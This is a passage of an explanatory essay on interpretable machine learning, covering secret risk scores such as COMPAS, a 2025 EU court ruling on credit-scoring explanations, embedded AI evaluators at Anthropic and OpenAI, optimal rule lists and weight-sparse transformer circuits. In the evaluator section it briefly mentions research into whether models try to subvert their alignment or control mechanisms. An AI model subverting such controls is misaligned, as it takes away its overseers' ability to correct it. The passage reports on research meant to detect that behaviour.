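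The 1% error rate is assumed for illustration, and the calculation counts mistakes anywhere on the form, including in answers that never affect the score. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, responded to a similar count in 2018 by stating that its risk score has only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire serves a separate assessment of people's needs. With six inputs, the share of forms with a relevant error falls from 73% to about 6%. Without the formula, outsiders can't check which figure is closer to the truth.

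Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Rudin describes an argument that such mistakes are a kind of procedural unfairness, because a typing error could lead to different bail or parole decisions for two people with identical histories. A prisoner who finds a wrong answer on his form can show that it is wrong, but not that correcting it would have changed his score. With a published points system, his lawyer could recalculate the score in a few minutes.

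### The case for keeping models secret

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their models secret. A firm that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could do the calculation themselves, and Rudin sees no clear business model for selling a transparent three-line rule list. She concedes that some models might not have been built if their developers had been required to publish them, such as BreezoMeter's air-quality model, which Google used during the California wildfires of 2018.

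But Rudin also uses BreezoMeter as an example of what can go wrong. During the fires, its model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while several other models rated it dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable answer. Outsiders could not find out why the proprietary model had failed. More broadly, Rudin objects that companies profit from predictions while other people suffer from the bad ones. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistyped entry, while the company that designed the score loses nothing. These problems suggest that the commercial argument is weakest for public decisions where a free and equally accurate alternative already exists, though they don't refute it, since the incentive to invent things is real.

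Another defence of secrecy is that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, anything an applicant does to raise her score should also make her a safer borrower, and publishing how the score is calculated would encourage her to do it.

This works well for the lender's rule list, because someone who pays off debt to get past the first rule is less likely to default. It works less well when an input is only a sign of risk. Suppose a lender found that people who apply at three in the morning default more often. If it published that rule, those applicants would apply later in the day and be just as likely to default. The lender could drop the input and lose some accuracy, but a bank trying to detect fraud may have little except signs of this kind, and fraudsters actively look for ways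 around them. Rudin says only that it's "not clear" the gaming argument generally makes sense, which seems about right.

One proposed compromise is for the company to keep the model secret and give each applicant a counterfactual explanation. Rudin objects that several changes might each reverse the decision, and the company doesn't know which is easiest for the applicant. She might win approval either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Only she knows which she could manage, and her answer may change once she tries. If she could see the whole model, she could look for the easiest route herself.

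### What each cause does to each approach

Publishing a model removes the secrecy but not the complexity. If Rudin is right that the COMPAS formula is simple enough to follow, anyone with some patience could understand it once Equivant published it. Developers of open-weight language models have already published the weights, but researchers still can't tell how the models work just by inspecting those weights.

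Secrecy also leaves a model intrinsically interpretable to its owner. The lender can read and debug its secret rule list, and can truthfully tell an applicant that the first rule applied. But to her, that letter looks the same as one reporting the lender's guess about its network. Outsiders need some kind of access to check whether the owner's explanation is honest.

The post hoc methods people can use depend on their access to the model. With query access alone, they can change inputs and observe the outputs, or fit a surrogate model to the outputs. Methods that measure or alter a network's internal activity require its weights. Outsiders who can't submit queries, as may be the case with COMPAS, can only study records of past decisions, in which nobody has varied one input while holding the others constant.

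Limited access is a bigger obstacle when a model is complex. Testing each of 130 inputs once, by changing it and leaving the rest alone, takes 131 queries, including one with nothing changed. Testing every pair for interactions takes another 8,385. A company that charges for each query or limits how many a customer can make therefore makes interactions harder to find, even if it doesn't intend to.

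By contrast, an outsider can work out a secret model from its outputs if the model is simple. Suppose a model starts with a constant, adds points for each "yes" answer to 12 yes-or-no questions, and returns the total. An outsider submits a case that answers "no" to everything and gets the constant. Changing one answer at a time to "yes" then shows how many points each question adds, so 13 queries reveal all 13 numbers in the model. The same principle applies if the company returns only "approved" or "refused", but the process takes longer.

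Rudin concludes that because outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a sparse model, its owner has a reason to make it more complicated. Secrecy can therefore cause complexity. A company that follows this incentive will eventually find its own model harder to read, and will have to use post hoc methods on a model it could have kept simple.

### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

In Europe, people who face automated decisions have a legal right to some account of them, and companies have argued that trade secrecy limits this right. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

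Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. An expert appointed by a Viennese court said she would need the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores produced by the same calculation in the six months before and after hers.

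The Court of Justice held instead that CK had a right to an explanation, in a concise and intelligible form, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, and the complexity of the calculation would not excuse the company from explaining it.

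The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever this would endanger a trade secret. The ruling didn't settle CK's own dispute, which remained a matter for the national court, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

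Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether the European right to an explanation required the explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" go some way towards requiring faithfulness, and the Court held that the company must explain how it arrived at the score the operator had used. But the ruling does not seem to require a complete explanation. A lender with a million-weight network could presumably comply by giving true counterfactuals, so the ruling doesn't oblige anyone to use a readable model.

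The Court's remark about formulas concerns what Burrell calls technical illiteracy, since CK might not have understood the equation even if she had seen it. If the company explains it to her in plain terms instead, she may not be able to check the explanation herself. If the formula stays secret, she depends on an authority or a court to compare it with what the company told her.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

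In late 2026, two AI companies adopted a similar arrangement without a court order and showed secret material to a few outsiders. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which does such evaluations itself, argues that this misses dangers that arise while a company is still using the model internally, as well as risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

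In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. The concern about malicious actors has little to do with protecting a loan score's formula, and Rudin's replies to the commercial and gaming arguments don't address it.

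According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, including customer data and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Readers will therefore get METR's conclusions about the models, but perhaps not the technical details needed to check a claim about how one works.

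In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, on varying terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will study whether models try to subvert their alignment or control mechanisms, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.

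*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's conditions in more detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working towards an answer. The staff can also see selected internal evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. The published terms don't mention access to the weights, which any method that alters a model's internal calculations would require.

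Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

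Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so readers will know where the gaps are, but they will have no common standard for judging them. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

Even perfect access would only move the assessors from the secret column of the table to the open one, where they would still be studying networks that the companies' own engineers can't read. Much of their work therefore consists of running tests and examining behaviour. An assessor can find out that a company has described its evaluations misleadingly, because people wrote the evaluations and other people can read them, but finding out why a model produced a particular answer is as hard for METR as it is for Anthropic.

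### Contracts that limit copying

Hiding a model's weights doesn't stop anyone from distilling it, because a company that sells access to a model has to give customers the model's outputs. AI companies therefore also use contracts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models.

Companies wrote these restrictions to protect their business from imitation, but the restrictions could also affect interpretability. Suppose the lender pays for a commercial language model to assess loan applications, then trains a small decision tree on its answers. If the lender uses the tree only to explain the language model's decisions, the tree doesn't seem to compete with anything. If the lender cancels its subscription and lets the tree decide, the tree has replaced the language model for this task. Whether that counts as competition would depend on the exact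 wording of the contract, and a cautious lender would ask before training the tree.

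## Small models that can be read directly

Publishing a model helps most people only if they can read it. Rule lists, sparse decision trees, scoring systems and additive models are arguably the most readable. All of them work on tables of data, with a row for each person and a column for each feature. People doubt them mainly because they expect such small models to predict badly. Less often, they question whether people really understand them.

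### From inputs to a prediction

The lender's rule list checks its conditions in the same order for every applicant. A decision tree could instead check the income of heavily indebted applicants and the late payments of everyone else.

A scoring system adds up small whole-number points. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five items. Four of them add a point each, including being aged 18 to 24 and having two or more prior arrests, and being 40 or older subtracts a point. A table then converts the total into a risk:

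| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, for a risk of 50%. A 45-year-old with none scores −1, for a risk of 11.9%. The percentages follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7, but nobody has to know that to use the table.

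People wrote scoring systems by hand long before machine learning. Rudin traces them to a 1928 parole model by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, which gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The model was unfair, and the unfairness was easy to spot because the model was readable.

An additive model replaces the points with curves. Gao and colleagues give the general form, in which each input xᵢ has its own function fᵢ:

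F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In a linear model each function is a straight line, so the third late payment counts as much as the first. An additive model allows curves, so the effect of late payments can rise steeply at first and then level off. The lender can plot each curve and read off how much each feature contributes to any applicant's score.

Suppose the lender's model starts at −1.5, adds 2.2 because the applicant's debt is 65% of her income, and adds 0.4 for her two late payments. The total is 1.1, and the same kind of formula as before gives a probability of default of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)), or 75%. If late payments matter more for people with heavy debts, the lender can add a joint term, which is a function of both inputs. A joint term of 0.3 would bring the total to 1.4 and the probability to 80%. A person can read a joint term as a coloured grid, but a model with hundreds of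 grids is no longer small. Explainable boosting machines, a modern type of additive model, build the curves and a limited number of joint terms from many small corrections.

### Paying for size

A training algorithm that cares only about error will keep adding rules as long as each one fixes a few more mistakes. To keep the model small, the developer charges for size. Rudin writes the quantity to minimise as

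error + λ × size

where error is the fraction of training cases the model gets wrong and λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of size. For a rule list the size is the number of rules, and for a tree it can be the number of leaves.

Suppose the lender has a list of 3 rules with 34% error and a list of 20 rules with 32% error. At λ = 0.01 they score

0.34 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.37
0.32 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.52

and the short list wins easily. At λ = 0.001 the scores are 0.343 and 0.340, and the long list wins. The two lists tie at a λ of about 0.0012, which is the 2-point difference in error divided by the 17 extra rules.

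λ is the accuracy the lender will give up to remove one rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The lender can't work out λ from the data, because the data don't measure how much the people reading the list value a shorter one.

Scoring systems can use almost the same objective. RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind the arrest score above, allows only whole-number points from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty of λ for each item whose points aren't zero. It replaces the plain error rate with a loss that grows when the model is confidently wrong. Developers usually fit additive models in other ways, but Rudin thinks similar techniques could optimise them.

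### Why the best small model is hard to find

Small models are easy to read, but finding a good one is hard. The training algorithm for a neural network can reduce the error by shifting each weight slightly. A condition such as "three or more late payments" can't be changed gradually into another, so an algorithm has to compare a great many separate alternatives.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) counted the alternatives for an arrest-prediction problem with 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". The order of the rules matters, so the number of lists with five rules is

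122 × 121 × 120 × 119 × 118 ≈ 25 billion

By one estimate, checking every list of up to five rules would take nine hours, and checking every list of up to ten would take 21 million years. Scoring systems have the same problem. With 20 possible items and 21 possible values for each, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations.

The traditional shortcut is a greedy algorithm such as CART, from 1984, which picks the question that looks best at each step and doesn't reconsider the earlier ones. This is fast, but Rudin says that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. And if a greedy tree predicts badly, the lender can't tell whether no small tree would predict well or whether the algorithm failed to find one that does.

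Angelino and colleagues' algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), finds the best list without checking every list. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. A list stops at the first rule that applies to a person, so later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. The number of mistakes so far, plus λ for each rule so far, is therefore a minimum score for every list that begins with those rules.

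Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list found so far scores 0.37. CORELS tries an opening of two rules that already misclassifies 36% of the training cases. Any list with this opening must score at least

0.36 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.38

so CORELS discards them all. With 122 conditions, that one comparison eliminates almost 1.7 million five-rule lists.

Several other shortcuts tighten the search:

- An opening that scores 0.365 isn't over the limit yet, but adding even one rule would bring it to at least 0.375, so CORELS doesn't extend it.
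- A rule that decides fewer than 1% of the cases can't reduce the error by a percentage point, so it can't belong to the best list.
- The same opening rules in a different order leave the same people for the rest of the list to deal with. CORELS keeps only the best order, which for five rules means one out of 120.
- If ten people have identical records and four of them were arrested, every possible model will get at least four of them wrong. CORELS can add these unavoidable mistakes to the minimum score.

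On the arrest data, CORELS found the best list in about a second and needed about a minute to prove that no other list was better. When Angelino and colleagues switched off the calculation for people with identical records, the program was still running after two hours, and they stopped it when it had used about 250 gigabytes of memory. The most important shortcut depended on the data. On a set of police searches in New York, it was keeping only the best order.

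The proof of optimality shows only that no list built from those candidate conditions has a better score on the training data at that λ. Another list could still do better on new cases, and someone had to choose the conditions, including where to divide age into bands. Lowering λ slows the search because fewer long lists can be ruled out. On the New York data, the average time rose from 0.6 seconds at λ = 0.04 to nearly 27 minutes at λ = 0.0025.

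The extra effort can produce a better model. Goel and colleagues had earlier proposed a scoring rule to help police decide when to search somebody for a weapon. They started from a regression with 7,705 variables, kept the three with the largest coefficients, and rounded those coefficients to 3, 1 and 1. Angelino and colleagues found that, at a threshold of one point, officers would have to search people in more than 30% of the stops in the data. A CORELS list of about five rules recovered a similar share of the weapons with searches in well under 25% of stops.

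### Three rules and COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS against COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use, on records from Broward County, Florida. They had 6,907 people whom the county had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014, and they predicted who would face a new charge within two years. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. In seven of the ten rounds, CORELS produced this list or an equivalent one:

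1. If aged 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict none.

The other three rounds added one more rule of the same kind. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. This difference is much smaller than the variation between rounds, so the two are about equally accurate. Neither accuracy is impressive, since predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time. Random forests, a more complex method that combines the votes of many large trees, showed no statistically significant advantage on the same data. A list that used only age and prior offences had similar accuracy.

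The comparison somewhat favours the rule list. CORELS learned from Broward County's own records, whereas experts had designed COMPAS for general use. COMPAS also gives a score from 1 to 10, so Angelino and colleagues had to convert it to yes or no by counting 5 and above as a prediction of a new charge. This discards any value the finer grades had for a judge. Even so, the test provides no evidence that the long COMPAS questionnaire improves accuracy.

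The rule list is readable, but it has the same kind of racial disparity for which ProPublica had criticised COMPAS. Both models wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants than for white ones, by similar margins. Angelino and colleagues point out that the black defendants in the data were younger than the white defendants and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes against 2.6. They claim only that a transparent model makes fairness easier to debate, not that their list is fair. For example, a defence lawyer can see that the third rule counts prior offences and argue about whether it should.

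### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin disputes the common belief that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. Rudin argues that when data are properly prepared and come as a table of meaningful features, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models get easier to explain, but the chart is not based on data. Rudin also objects to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

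Rudin argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out much of the benefit of readability. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with some records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate final models were sparse.

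Rudin's other main example is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes. This is good evidence about one lending dataset, though Rudin was on that team and gives no figures for the comparison.

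In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) used two public datasets to train models that predict which students will fail, from 1,044 Portuguese school records, and which houses will sell for at least $645,000, from 21,613 sales in the Seattle area. They assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of its students and that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. So besides accuracy, they measured precision in the top quarter, which is the share of cases in a model's highest-ranked quarter that really were failing students or expensive houses. XGBoost, the best black box, adds up the predictions of many small trees.

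| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Simple baseline | 77% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The best readable model's accuracy was within about a percentage point of the best black box's in both cases. On the houses, the black box was 7 percentage points better at picking out the most expensive quarter, so every 1,000 inspections would include about 70 more houses that really were expensive. That difference would matter to a tax office, and it can't be seen from the accuracy figures alone. The student scores are somewhat too high for both kinds of model, because two of the features included information from the year being predicted.

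Choosing among readable models mattered at least as much as choosing between a readable model and an unreadable one. The decision tree was 6 points less accurate than logistic regression on the student data, but it was better at identifying expensive houses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark from January 2026, compares readable models on a much larger scale, with 16 methods and 216 real datasets. Of these datasets, 137 require predicting a quantity and 79 require a yes-or-no answer.

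In the benchmark, explainable boosting machines ranked first for predicting quantities, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models ranked last. For yes-or-no predictions, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, but the results of most other methods overlapped too much to rank reliably. Characteristics of the data, such as its size or class balance, didn't help predict which method would perform best. Algorithms that search for the best sparse tree took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree algorithms, but their trees were much smaller and predicted nearly as well.

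The benchmark includes no black boxes, so it can't establish how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. It does suggest that comparing a neural network with a straight-line model could overestimate the loss, because a readable model that fits curves might close the gap. The benchmark paper also cites a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which concentrates on additive models, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability.

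### The Rashomon set argument

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields, based on the Rashomon set, which is all the models that predict about equally well on a given dataset. If the best known model is 80% accurate and the lender will accept a loss of one percentage point, the set contains every possible model that is at least 79% accurate.

Because any dataset is finite, more than one model will fit it well. Rudin suspects that a great many often do, because very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data. The argument is that if these models are numerous and make varied predictions, some of them are probably close to simpler functions. Those simpler functions would also be accurate, so at least one of the accurate models is probably readable.

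The argument's weak point is the step from "many models" to "a simple one". Thousands of neural networks can recognise a cat about equally well, with different weights and different mistakes, but that doesn't mean a short list of rules about pixels can do it. Rudin concludes only that interpretable accurate models "often exist", and says they may be hard to find.

An algorithm like CORELS can test the argument for a particular dataset. It proves that no better list exists, so a large gap in training error between its best list and a black box would show that no rule list built from those conditions can match the black box on that data. A greedy algorithm couldn't show this. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every rule list in the Rashomon set, not just the best one. A lender could then pick the list its staff find most sensible, though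 equally accurate lists can give conflicting reasons for a decision.

Agarwal, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, proves within a formal framework that every simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. This result favors complex models, but it is compatible with Rudin's argument, because the guaranteed improvement may be small and Rudin needs only a readable model that is nearly as good as the best.

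Whether a nearly as accurate model is good enough depends on the decision, so Rudin suggests making organisations find out. One proposed rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because regulators wouldn't have to decide when two models perform equally well, and it would produce the comparisons that this debate lacks. It would still burden organisations, because readable models take more computing time and expert work, and Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have nobody trained to build them.

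### Images and text

The evidence that readable models lose little accuracy comes almost entirely from tabular data. A column such as "late payments" means the same thing in every row, whereas pixel 5,031 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next, so a fixed rule or curve for that pixel is of little use. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and for that field she advocates neural networks with interpretable parts instead of sparse models.

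Language has a similar problem, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. An additive model could give "good" a positive contribution to a film review's score and "not" a negative one, and a joint term could handle "not good", but that term wouldn't cover "not nearly as good as everyone told me". According to Gao and colleagues, linear and additive models were insufficient for complex language tasks. The lender therefore has good reason to expect a small model to do well on its table of incomes and debts, but not on the letters that applicants attach.

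### Whether people understand them

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether readable models help the people who use them. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model had two features or eight, and whether participants saw its coefficients or only its predictions. For nearly all the flats, every version gave the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

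In the first experiment of the series, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. This is roughly what Lipton means by simulatability. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On typical flats, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying it.

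The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's estimate for it was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Although the coefficients showed the cause of this mistake, people who could see them corrected it less than people who couldn't.

This result held up in some of the later experiments but not all of them:

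| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did seeing the coefficients make people worse at correcting the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

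Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from how strange the flat was. This would explain why the disadvantage disappeared when the warning drew attention back to the flat. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients also did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices, which suggests that a fully visible model can still be too much to take in. The researchers found this last pattern only when they went back over the data, so it is weaker evidence than the results of their planned analyses.

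Bell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with people who knew the field. They recruited 168 people who worked in education to use the student models and 168 who worked in property to use the house models. Each person used one readable model (a linear model or a decision tree) and one black box (a random forest). Participants had to predict the model's answer for one case and name the feature with the most influence on the model overall. Some of the black boxes came with Shapley values for that case, and the rest came with nothing extra.

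Overall, participants did no better with the readable models on either task, and they rated those models as more confusing. They were worst at naming the most important feature when they had a decision tree, apparently because they tended to pick the feature at the top, a habit Sokol and Vogt describe.

These results don't show that people understood the random forests. Everybody received a summary of which features mattered most to the model overall, so they could name the most important feature without following the model's calculations. Bell and colleagues also admit that the question confused some people, who named the feature that mattered most for the case in front of them. Each person attempted each task only once, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Bell and colleagues describe the result as people understanding what a black box does without necessarily knowing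 how it works. That may be enough for a loan officer, but probably not for somebody contesting a refusal.

Both studies tested people who were using a model for a few minutes, which is a different task from checking one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues checked the model themselves while designing their experiments. They read its coefficients, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and made up a flat with three bathrooms to exploit the flaw. They note that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box.

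## Neural networks trained to be partly readable

The lender needs a neural network to assess the letters that applicants attach. Developers can constrain one layer of a network, or one kind of connection, so that people can read it, and train the rest as usual. A claim that such a network is interpretable covers only the constrained part. If a network turns each letter into ten named scores and adds them up, the lender can check the addition but not how the network got from the letter to the scores.

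### Prototypes, concepts and attention

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Rudin, who recommends such networks for computer vision, describes one that identifies birds. It might call a bird a sparrow because its head resembles the head of a sparrow in the training set. A person can look at the two heads side by side but cannot see why the network found them similar, because it compares lists of numbers that it computes from the pictures in layers nobody can read. The numbers may be close because of the heads' colour, their feathers or the blur behind them. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes people barely notice, such as compressing the image file, could alter the similarity scores considerably.

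A concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a layer of named concepts that the prediction has to pass through. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs summarise the structure as

input → concepts → prediction

The lender's network might read a letter, give values between 0 and 1 to "recently lost a job", "has savings" and "disputes a debt", and predict default from a weighted sum of the three. To train it, the lender needs letters already labelled with these concepts. Training then reduces the errors in the concept values and in the default predictions at the same time.

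Reducing the second error can cause leakage. Suppose the value for "recently lost a job" is 0.91 for one applicant and 0.94 for another. A loan officer would read both as "yes". But if people who made spelling mistakes defaulted more often in the old loans, training can push the value up slightly for letters with spelling mistakes. The number then reflects both job loss and spelling, although its label mentions only job loss. Koh and colleagues avoided this by training the two halves separately and giving the second half the true concept labels instead of the network's own estimates.

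A short list of concepts also leaves out much of what a letter contains. Designers can pass the rest through an unlabelled side channel, as Ismail and colleagues did in 2024 for generative models, but the named concepts then explain less of the prediction.

Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights, though readable, explained anything. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that the existence of alternative weights doesn't make the model's own weights meaningless. They also argued that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on what someone expects of one.

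Whoever was right, a large attention weight can't show which word mattered if the network has already mixed information from different words. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, apply attention in every layer, so they do this mixing repeatedly.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, and a single concept is spread over many neurons. One suspected cause is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this by removing nearly all the connections. If a neuron can connect to only a few others, spreading a concept widely uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

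The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring the sign, and set the rest to zero. If a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −0.7 and the limit was two, they would keep only 0.9 and −0.7. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if later training steps made it large enough. The model started out dense, with all its weights in use, and the researchers gradually lowered the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also allowed only about one in four neurons to be active at once.

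Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to test whether this made the models easier to read. Each task is a choice between two possible next tokens (words or fragments of code). In one, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Other tasks depend on how many brackets are still open, or on whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone, which they call a circuit. Their program switched off as many parts as it could by freezing each one at its average value, while keeping the error low enough that the remaining circuit gave the right answer a probability of about 86% on a typical example. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance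 on the task.

The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An edge is a nonzero weight, and a node is a neuron or another single number that a layer reads or writes. The circuit works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

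These steps are the whole mechanism, and a person can check each one. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the network in total, so the 9 edges account for only part of what these components do.

In the circuit for counting brackets, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. With two open brackets, the average is 2/20, or 0.1, after 20 tokens, but only 0.02 after 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did, even with the parts outside the circuit switched back on. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because an invented explanation would have been unlikely to lead to the discovery of an error that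 nobody had noticed.

The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day. The circuit that tracks a variable's type was only partly clear. In the more complex circuits, many nodes still have more than one function.

### Whether the circuits describe the model

A small circuit that does a task isn't necessarily the mechanism the full model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. In one test, researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other texts, instead of freezing it at its average. In their early experiments, circuits had much more trouble passing this test.

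Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models tended to have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weak on one of the three tasks. Drori also tried a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she". If the search can assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do, finding a circuit is weak evidence that the model works that way.

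Some parts also changed their function when Drori isolated them. In the full model, one attention head attended mainly to the person's name. In the isolated circuit, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit got the right answer by other means. Another node tracked the first person's gender in the circuit but not in the full model.

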